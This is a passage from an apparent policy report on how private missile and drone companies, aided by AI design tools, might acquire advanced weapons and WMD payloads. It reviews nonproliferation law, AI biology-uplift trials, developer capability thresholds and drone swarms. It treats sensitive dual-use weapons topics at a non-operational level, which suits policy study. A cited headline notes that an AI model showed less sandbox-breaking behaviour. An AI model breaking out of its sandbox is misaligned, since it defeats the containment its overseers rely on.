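There are few company cases to study, but scholars' theories about why some weapons spread quickly and others hardly at all can help. These theories are mostly about states, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a private firm funded by investors.

### Money, organisation, complexity and skill

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state or other actor needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. In his adoption-capacity theory, these requirements determine how fast an innovation spreads. The aircraft carrier shows why organisation matters. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, because it had the world's best battleship fleet, at first wanted carrier planes to act as spotters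 for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applies the theory to AI. He expects technology with a commercial base to spread faster than technology that comes only from military research, which is harder for rivals to copy. This implies that a well-funded start-up can enter the market quickly, especially with weapons made from civilian parts, since it has no fighter pilots or older product lines to protect. Its customer may be slower, because an army has to train crews and find a use for the weapon.

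Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the most advanced weapons have become too complex for a newcomer to build with money alone. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Because any part may interfere with any other, a thousand times as many parts means about a million times as many pairs to check. Copying such a weapon therefore requires what they call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. Civilian factories can seldom supply this capacity, because the requirements have become too specialised.

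On this view, a rich company without weapons experience would struggle. Japan had money, advanced electronics and decades of joint weapons production with the United States, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much to produce. However, Gilli and Gilli write about state-of-the-art systems such as stealth fighters and attack submarines. They note that before the First World War self-taught people could build aircraft engines in their own repair shops. A cheap strike drone is closer in complexity to those early aircraft than to an F-35.

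MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the main obstacle is skill. They define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy (quoted in *Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. People usually pass it on face to face.

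Their best-known evidence concerns the first copies of the American atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

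Tacit knowledge does not account for all of these delays, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Their theory implies that a missile company's speed depends on whom it hires, because an experienced team can save it years of trial and error.

### From airframe to mass production

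The airframe of a slow drone or subsonic cruise missile is the easiest part for a newcomer. Engineers understand the aerodynamics well, and ordinary software can simulate them. AI could speed up this work, but there is little time to save. Fire Point flew its first drone within about three months of its founding.

At high speeds, materials become the bottleneck. The skin of the SR-71, an American spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, got hotter than 600°F (about 315°C). Gilli and Gilli record that Lockheed had to develop special fuels, structural materials, sealants, wiring and manufacturing tools for the plane. AI can help engineers choose among materials, but a supplier still has to make them and someone has to test them at high temperatures.

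Propulsion offers the best public evidence of what design software can do. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has built Noyron, a system that turns performance targets into the shape of an engine. It works from physics, engineering rules and the limits of the manufacturing process, and its developers add lessons from tests. In March 2026 LEAP 71 and HBD, a Shanghai maker of metal 3D printers, exhibited a rocket engine that Noyron had designed for 200 kilonewtons of thrust, roughly the force needed to lift 20 tonnes. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* reports that HBD printed it as a single piece in 289 hours and, by HBD's own account, succeeded at the first attempt.

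A printed engine still has to survive firing. The firings 3D Printing Industry describes were of smaller engines, including some with a tenth of the thrust. Its article *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines* quotes LEAP 71's chief executive, Josefine Lissner, as saying that the company had tested several engine types "at a cadence of weeks". The Exploration Company, a European space firm, has licensed Noyron for five years, but it will still check and test every design as usual. The technology thus shortens the work between tests.

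The 200-kilonewton engine also suits space launchers better than most missiles, because it burns methane and liquid oxygen, which crews must keep extremely cold. Armies generally prefer solid propellant because they can store a loaded missile and fire it at short notice. A solid-motor maker needs chemicals, a plant that can handle explosives safely, and workers who can produce the same motor repeatedly. Design software does not directly ease a shortage of any of these.

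For hypersonic engines, the published gains come even earlier in the process. In May 2026, GE Aerospace reported that generative AI had produced a preliminary ramjet layout in seconds, a task that usually takes engineers weeks or months (Military + Aerospace Electronics, *GE Aerospace demonstrates AI-assisted hypersonic propulsion design*). This was a proof of concept, and engineers still had to review the layout.

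Guidance depends on sensors and software. A company must buy or make the sensors, and export controls cover many of them. AI looks more promising for software, which Gilli and Gilli blame for most of the delays and problems in advanced weapons. Coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, therefore address a bottleneck.

Software that recognises targets has already moved from civilian to military use. Russia's Lancet drone uses a commercial Nvidia computer module to identify targets in the last part of its flight. However, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that its makers may not notice before it is used in combat. A company that replaces an expensive seeker with a camera and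 a trained model therefore saves on parts but has to do more testing.

Re-entry matters mainly for longer-range ballistic missiles, whose warheads come back through the atmosphere at great speed. New makers struggle to obtain the necessary materials, test facilities and data from earlier flights, much of which governments keep secret. Simulation helps most where engineers have measurements to check it against, and a new company has few. A short-range missile like the FP-7 comes down more slowly and heats up less, so its success is weak evidence that a firm could handle re-entry at ranges of several thousand kilometres.

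Even a space-launch company would have much to learn at this point. Kolja Brockmann and Markus Schiller write for SIPRI that a space launcher needs more speed than a ballistic missile but less accuracy. Its operators can take months to prepare and wait for good weather, while soldiers may have to fire a missile in any weather and under attack. Many missiles later became satellite launchers, but Brockmann and Schiller know of no space launcher used directly as a missile.

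Flight testing needs a range, cleared airspace, tracking equipment and people who can interpret a failure. AI can search test data for the cause of a fault, but in peacetime the home government decides who may use the range and when. This limit is looser in war. Ukrainian firms, for example, can refine their weapons in combat, under conditions that no range can reproduce.

AI could shorten a missile programme by speeding up redesign and by replacing some tests with simulation, and the second effect could matter as much as the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs six rounds of work before its missile is reliable, and that each round takes two months of redesign, three of building and one of testing. The programme lasts 36 months. If AI cuts redesign time to almost nothing, the programme lasts about 24 months. It also lasts 24 months if redesign takes as long as before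 but better simulation reduces the number of rounds to four. With both improvements, it lasts about 16 months.

There is no good public measure yet of how much AI speeds up the whole process of developing an engine. In July 2026, MIT announced a student competition on whether AI can shorten the full cycle of designing, building and testing a jet engine (MIT News, *Can AI build a jet engine?*, 2026). A result from such a contest would be more informative than another preliminary design produced quickly with AI.

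Mass production is usually the last bottleneck and often the longest. A launch company can build one rocket for one customer and improve the next, but a missile maker must produce large numbers that work after months or years in storage. This takes factories, steady supplies and experienced workers. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that shipbuilding workers need six to eight years to reach at least 90% of their best productivity. Missile workers may learn faster because they repeat the same job more often. Fire Point's delays with the FP-7 show that a working prototype is not enough for mass production. AI can help with inspection and planning but cannot make up for a missing propellant ingredient.

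### Whether AI can copy skill

If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, AI might lower it in a way that manuals could not. A beginner can ask a language model why a test failed, describe the available materials and try again. Noyron goes further, because engineers have built their design rules and test experience into the software. Another company can license it and get some of the expertise it would once have had to hire.

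Knowledge that looks tacit in one period may become explicit in the next. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge allows for this, since it includes knowledge that people have merely not written down yet. For example, Gilli and Gilli describe how nineteenth-century manufacturers broke down craftsmen's skills into simple tasks that semi-skilled workers could perform. Ford later let writers publish its methods in full, which helped other industries copy the assembly line.

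But the two researchers had already heard a version of the argument. By the 1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, running on the world's most powerful computers. Designers told the researchers emphatically that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Today's AI is far more capable, so the interviews cannot settle whether it could replace that judgement. They show that experts can put a great deal of knowledge into software and still rely on experience to decide when to trust it.

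An AI model learns best from what people have recorded, but companies and governments keep much of their test data secret, and a technician may never write down how a good batch of propellant looks or feels. An AI system at an established manufacturer could learn from decades of private records, while one at a start-up would have much less data, at least until the company had run many tests of its own. AI could therefore widen the lead of experienced firms in some areas while helping newcomers in others.

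The stronger reply is that knowledge was never the only barrier. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but could not copy them because its milling machines were not accurate enough. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a nuclear weapons programme needs, and much of it is physical or institutional: fissile material, processing plants, money, organisations that can manage large construction projects, and test sites. A missile programme needs different materials, but it also needs a factory and a place for test flights.

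Gilli and Gilli made a similar argument in *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019). They acknowledged the worry that AI and 3D printing might offer newcomers a cheaper route, but argued that copying, inventing and disrupting had all become harder, especially for ships and aircraft meant to face capable opponents. Noyron's engines and modern coding agents came later, and they have weakened the argument about scarce design skill more than the argument about test facilities and precise manufacturing.

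If AI makes design knowledge easier to obtain, more companies will get far enough to need machine tools, propellant chemicals and a test range. Governments would then gain more from controlling those goods and sites than from guarding drawings. 3D printing complicates such controls because one large machine can replace several specialised ones. Brockmann and Schiller also note that some metal-printing technology used by launch start-ups was not on the control lists when they wrote.

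Experience also spreads without AI, when engineers change jobs. Brockmann and Schiller count about 117 projects for small launchers, involving companies in 26 countries, although only a few such rockets entered service in the previous decade. Many of these companies will fail, and their engineers will look for work elsewhere. A missile programme stuck on a specific problem could gain more from hiring one of these engineers than from better design software.

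### Skills that leave war zones

War also produces experienced people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines what happens when these people and their weapons move elsewhere, as part of a wider study of whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers add much more to catastrophic risk than most AI researchers assume.

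They first built a causal model for each danger. They then broke the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors multiplied together: how often groups attempt an attack, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a successful attack does. Finally, they judged whether each factor would rise, using published research, historical cases and the British intelligence scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability.

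Military capability can spread from a war zone in two main ways. Fighters may travel there to train, or a state may arm and instruct a group that fights on its behalf. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 small drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. According to the same reports, this help played only a modest role, and the group had made drones since 2019. Armies can also copy weapons they capture, as the United States did when it based its LUCAS drone on an Iranian Shahed.

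The evidence for the training route is suggestive but thin. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but this was before the reports of infiltration, and Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the infiltration.

The table shows whether they think each factor will increase. The last two rows cover dangers that come mainly from AI itself. They think wars make these dangers worse by producing more radicalised and experienced people.

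| Pathway | More attempts | More successes | Greater damage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Likely or probable soon; highly likely as AI advances | Unlikely now; realistic possibility as AI advances | Moderate |
| AI help with planning attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest of the three |

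These ratings concern only the direction of change. "Highly likely" means the success rate will very probably rise, but the rise could be small. The ratings also assume that armed groups will get hold of sufficiently capable AI.

The study's most useful finding for missile companies is that the war-zone transfers observed so far have carried human skill, not AI capability. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because people still had to travel or work together to pass the skill on. It also suggests a commercial route that the study does not examine, in which engineers who have built long-range drones and missiles in Ukraine could take jobs abroad when the war ends. But nearly all the study's recent cases involve small drones, which an operator can learn to use in weeks, so they do not show that a few veterans could set up a ballistic missile factory.

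### How the theories fit the companies

The complexity argument fits the record of Fire Point and Castelion best, if complexity means how advanced a weapon the maker is attempting. Fire Point moved fastest with a simple drone and relied on Soviet hardware and designs for its harder weapons, while Castelion's early flight used a basic test vehicle. Neither company has tried to match a major power's most advanced weapons, so their speed does not contradict Gilli and Gilli.

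Horowitz's theory better explains why Ukraine's army put new weapons to use sooner than the US Navy did. His distinction between commercial and military technology also predicts that drones would come before ballistic missiles. The theory explains less about the FP-7, which has not yet been produced in the promised quantities despite money, a willing organisation and an eager customer.

The tacit-knowledge account fits Castelion, which has rocket and missile veterans. It explains less about Fire Point, whose leaders were new to the arms industry, though they hired staff from older industrial firms. Perhaps a company can build a drone without veterans but needs them more as the weapon becomes harder to build.

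The FP-9 will be a better test of how much complexity holds back private firms than anything the two companies have finished. It is meant to carry four times the FP-7's payload and fly more than three times as far. If Fire Point can soon make it in large numbers, complexity is a weaker barrier to private firms than Gilli and Gilli's theory implies.

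## Nuclear, chemical and biological payloads: barriers and tests of AI help

If Fire Point's FP-9 performs as the company claims, it will be a Category I delivery system whatever warhead it carries. With ordinary explosive, it could wreck a building or crater a runway. To make it a weapon of mass destruction, someone has to make or obtain a nuclear device, or enough of a chemical or biological agent, and then adapt that payload so that it still works after launch and flight.

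A missile company's engineers know propulsion, structures and guidance, but the payload requires nuclear engineers, chemists or microbiologists, who work in separate facilities under separate licences. The company would also need a buyer. Nine states have nuclear weapons and can pay contractors to work on them. Almost every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a firm that depends on investors and public contracts has no open market for them. A government that wanted them would have to order them in secret.

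### Nuclear warheads

The main barrier to building a nuclear warhead is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because producing either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide for long. A start-up that can raise a billion dollars might be able to pay for part of such a plant, but it could hardly run one without its government knowing. The next barrier is skill, since a warhead small and rugged enough for a missile is much harder to build than a crude device. Criminal law is another barrier. In the United States, for example, it is a crime for a private person to help make an atomic weapon outside the government's programme.

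General design knowledge is the weakest barrier because much of it has been public for decades. Better design tools, including AI, would mostly lower this barrier and have less effect on the stronger ones.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory, including material that private companies hold. Inspectors check plant operators' records against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. These safeguards work best at declared sites. Finding secret sites depends more on intelligence, satellite images and the wider access that some states grant voluntarily.

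Safeguards restrict companies much less in countries that already have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In these nine countries, its own government is the main check on a company working on warheads. Private contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories for the government.

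American companies that help nuclear programmes abroad face a separate rule. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Secretary of Energy authorise US persons to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States. The implementing regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, sorts activities into two groups (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). Some have a general authorisation, so the company needs no further permission but may have to file reports. Others need a specific authorisation, which the company must apply for and the Department of Energy can refuse.

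Part 810 covers unclassified technology and assistance, according to the Mercatus Center's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, so an engineer's advice can need permission even if no equipment crosses a border. Such help can do great damage, as when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to several states. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) was the rule's first comprehensive update since 1986. Other laws govern domestic work, so Part 810 would affect a missile company mainly if it moved into nuclear energy and sought foreign customers.

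### Chemical agents

Chemical weapons need no rare element. Many of the starting materials have ordinary industrial uses, and a plant that misused them might look like any other chemical works from outside. Control of materials is therefore the weakest barrier, even though the Australia Group's members require export licences for the precursors that worry them most. The skill required is a stronger barrier. Producing a toxic substance in quantity without killing the workers, storing it and spreading it effectively are separate problems, and experience with explosive warheads helps little with any of them.

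Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, is the closest historical case of a private organisation with money and trained scientists. It made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than one might expect given its resources. Its attempts at biological weapons failed altogether.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states must make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on their territory and declare the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors then visit some of those plants. The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, though governments have avoided using this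 power. Export controls on delivery equipment, such as China's controls on drones with aerosol dispensers, add a little more protection.

### Biological agents

Living agents reproduce, so inspectors cannot account for them by weight as they do with plutonium. The equipment needed to produce them overlaps heavily with what vaccine makers and university laboratories use, and the facility can be small. The risk of detection is therefore the weakest barrier. The main barriers for a company are the need for specialist skill and national laws that criminalise weapons work and restrict who may keep dangerous pathogens.

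The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, and members now rely mainly on exchanging information about their laboratories. They must prohibit and prevent the acquisition of biological weapons on their territory, but SIPRI notes that this duty is less detailed than the one in the chemical convention. Detecting a company's biological work therefore falls almost entirely to its own government.

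### Resolution 1540 and the authorised company

After the Khan network came to light, governments wanted a rule that would also bind states outside the treaties, and in 2004 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*. According to a briefing by Chatham House, a London think tank, the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which let it bind every state. The resolution bars governments from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It also requires governments to pass and enforce laws against such activity and to maintain export and other domestic controls.

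The definitions in the UN Security Council resolution exclude most private missile companies. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A company that builds a missile under a defence ministry's contract acts under such authority, even if it is entirely privately owned. The resolution also counts a missile as a means of delivery only if it is "specially designed" to carry a nuclear, chemical or biological payload. A missile designed for a conventional warhead therefore falls outside the definition, even if it could carry one of those payloads.

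The resolution would apply if the company started payload work on its own initiative, because it would then be a non-state actor and its government would have to stop it. It is less clear whether the resolution would apply if a state secretly ordered the work. A government that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot lawfully order chemical weapons, so a contractor that fills such an order arguably lacks lawful authority. But the government that placed the order would also be responsible for prosecuting the contractor.

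### Trials with novices

Because skill is the main obstacle to biological weapons, AI advice could help more with them than with nuclear weapons. Researchers have therefore focused on biology when measuring uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves a person's or team's performance at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind.

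They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

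Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they got stuck. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

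So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices using mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a modest one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills best by watching someone else.

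*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems done on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Most participants said that safeguards caused them little difficulty. The contrast with the results of Hong and colleagues suggests that AI helps novices much more with finding answers than with carrying them out, although the two trials also used different tasks and measures.

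Tests of newer models can still be inconclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either an early version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. Reflection found no statistically significant difference between the groups and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial does not support that conclusion because it only compared the models with each other, and both could have helped a great deal. One participant's result was also so far from the rest that it could shift a group's average.

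### What developers find when they test experts

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tests its models with experts as well as novices and compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. A defence company is more like that well-resourced team than like the people with basic training in CB-1.

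Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The company does not claim to have proved that its models meet CB-1, but it applies the safeguards because it cannot rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

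Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2 but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. This is the finding closest to a company's situation. In one of Anthropic's tests, five teams each had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

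Anthropic also ran exercises on harmless problems, in which scientists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours. The table compares three of them.

| Model | Exercise | Result | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Six teams protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | 40 to 95 working days |
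| Mythos 5.1 | Five teams, same problem | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart | Not given |
| Mythos 5.2 | Separate problems on bacteria-killing viruses and rare earths, with 16 participants each | A specialist team had the top-rated report; no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | 15 working days |

The first result is weak evidence that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. With three teams on each side, one or two unusually good scientists could have decided it, and the specialists came out ahead when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1. The time estimates are graders' opinions about different problems, so the fall from months to 15 days does not mean that the later model saved less time. The teams also only wrote plans. Nobody tried to carry them out in a laboratory, where the novices in the earlier trial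 had most of their trouble.

Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. The model rarely produced new ideas, made errors that only an expert would catch and started with overly optimistic plans. An experienced team can correct such mistakes, so these weaknesses are a smaller barrier to a company with good scientists than to a beginner.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that these tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance and asked what score would have changed the company's mind. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive exercises with human participants.

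Earlier in 2026 Anthropic narrowed its definition of CB-2. The threshold had covered models that significantly help threat actors in general, and it now covers models that can replace world-leading specialists. In his review of *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and doubted that a shortage of top specialists is the only important obstacle. The narrower definition is poorly suited to companies, because a firm that already employs good scientists could gain a great deal from a model that saves each of them months of work without replacing any.

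The model available to a company may also be weaker than the one Anthropic tested without safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most requests for biology research and passes them to an older model. Organisations with approved uses can apply for access to Mythos itself. These limits should hold for an ordinary customer, but Anthropic conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model. A contractor working for such a state might then gain access too.

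### A trial that would fit a company

None of these trials tests a company with engineers, money and a government customer. Hong and colleagues' volunteers worked alone and did not have to buy supplies or set up a laboratory, and the AI models they used are now more than a year old. Anthropic's expert teams are more like such a company, but they worked together for days at most and built nothing. The trials also leave out nuclear weapons.

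The novices' results are a poor guide to how much AI would help a company. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that states and groups with similar resources may gain proportionally less from AI because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain for them could matter more. For example, using invented numbers, if AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and an expert team's from 40% to 50%, the novice would have the larger relative gain (100% against 25%), but the team's chance would rise by ten percentage points rather than one.

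A relevant trial would recruit whole teams from engineering and biotechnology companies and randomly give half of them a current model without safety filters, under secure conditions. Each team would spend several months on a harmless project of similar difficulty, such as getting an unfamiliar laboratory process to work reliably. It would have a budget, order its own supplies and could hire outside help. Independent judges would test the finished product. The review recommends measuring information-finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, to show where AI saves time and where a team still has to wait for a delivery or repeat an experiment.

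The main difficulty with such a trial is cost. If half the teams would succeed without AI and three-quarters with it, the trial would need about 58 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With five people per team, that is 580 professionals for several months. Recording how long each team takes would be cheaper, because times carry more information than pass or fail results, so fewer teams are needed. If AI shortened the work by 0.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical spread in teams' times), about 26 teams in each group would be enough.

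Even a trial on this scale could not measure the effect of having a government as a customer. A ministry can supply restricted materials, grant permits and keep a project secret, and for a nuclear payload this help would matter more than any gain in skill. The results would be most useful for biology, where there are no treaty inspectors and governments rely heavily on expertise being scarce.

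## Whether drone swarms can be weapons of mass destruction

Large numbers of drones carrying only conventional explosives might cause mass casualties. AI-centred companies already sell strike drones and software to coordinate them. If a large enough swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction, these companies are closer to making one than most missile companies are.

### What makes a swarm

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, defines a swarm as several uncrewed vehicles that share an objective and communicate to adjust their behaviour. A person may still approve each shot. Kallenborn contrasts swarms with "drones en masse", which do not coordinate with one another; people direct them live or program their movements in advance.

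People can pay attention to only so many drones when directing each one individually, while drones in a swarm coordinate with each other to divide the work. But a swarm is harder to build, and a defender can jam the links between its drones.

Most large drone operations so far have used drones en masse, meaning that many fly at once without coordinating with each other. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn cites Intel's displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, as evidence that swarms are easy to scale up. Yet he notes in his study that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics followed preset paths and did not communicate. Such shows are evidence that one operator can launch thousands of drones, but not that the drones can coordinate. In a US military test, 103 unarmed microdrones made decisions collectively, which is better evidence of coordination,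 though on a much smaller scale.

Drones can have strategic effects without forming a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from inside Russia and damaged several bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. According to President Zelensky, each drone had its own operator.

### Kallenborn's argument

Kallenborn applies the term "weapon of mass destruction" only to drone swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning that they move and choose targets without human control. He first has to define the term, because the US government alone has used 20 definitions. Some list types of weapon, so they give no guidance about new ones. Others go by the damage done, so they would include the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. He therefore asks why governments treat these weapons as a class and finds three reasons: they cause great harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they injure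 in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation.

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Harm grows with the number of drones and the size of their weapons, so a swarm can pass any casualty threshold.
2. People cannot direct a very large swarm, so it will probably have to choose its own targets.
3. Software cannot yet reliably tell civilians from soldiers.
4. A very large armed swarm would therefore kill indiscriminately and on a mass scale, as existing weapons of mass destruction do.

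Kallenborn accepts that drone swarms injure people in ordinary ways, with bullets and explosives. He treats great harm and indiscriminate killing as enough to make swarms weapons of mass destruction, but does not say how many of the three features a weapon must have.

A large enough drone swarm can be a weapon of mass destruction, but explosive power alone is a weak basis for that claim. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Fire Point's FP-1 drone carries up to 60 kg, so matching that tonnage would take at least 250,000 drones. At about $55,000 each, they would cost nearly $14 billion. This comparison understates the damage drones can do, because many small charges spread damage more efficiently than one huge blast. But small charges kill large numbers of people only if the drones reach their targets, so the danger depends heavily on the targeting software.

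Telling civilians from soldiers takes more than recognising objects. A camera might distinguish a rifle from a rake, but a farmer may carry a rifle, and the laws of war protect wounded soldiers. In 2012 the roboticist Noel Sharkey expected that within 50 years robots would be able to make this distinction only to a limited degree, at most, and in narrow circumstances. His colleague Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually do better than people, partly because they feel no fear and can risk holding their fire.

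Software that recognises vehicles is already used in combat, but there is no good public evidence that any weapon can reliably judge whether a person is surrendering. The premise therefore remains sound for swarms that hunt people in towns. It is weaker for swarms sent against warships on the open sea, where Kallenborn agrees that identifying targets is easier. It also has the odd consequence that a software update could move a swarm into or out of the category of weapons of mass destruction without any change to the drones.

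### A poor deterrent

Even if swarms can cause mass casualties, Kallenborn expects them to make a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent works only if the enemy believes the weapon will get through. Defenders can use guns, nets, lasers, microwaves, jamming or other drones against a swarm, and one inventory he cites listed 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones. A large swarm is also hard to hide, while nuclear missiles can be hidden in submarines and face few reliable defences.

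In one model he cites, eight drones could overwhelm an American destroyer's existing defences and score about four hits, but available jamming equipment would greatly reduce the number of hits. He expects swarms to be most effective against infantry and unprotected civilians. A swarm that could devastate an undefended town might therefore not be a convincing threat to a well-armed state.

### Whether the technology already exists

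Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, argues that drones need no new technology to become weapons of mass destruction. He writes that small airframes, indoor navigation and software that tracks people all exist, but still have to be combined cheaply in one small machine. In his view, such a weapon would be feasible sooner for attackers willing to kill civilians indiscriminately, because their software would not have to distinguish between people as well as it would on a battlefield.

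Choussat's detailed claims are more cautious. He calls the technology "already—or very nearly—ready" and leaves open whether cheap swarms will be universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years. He acknowledges that drones able to search buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and his much lower price for a disposable version is a projection.

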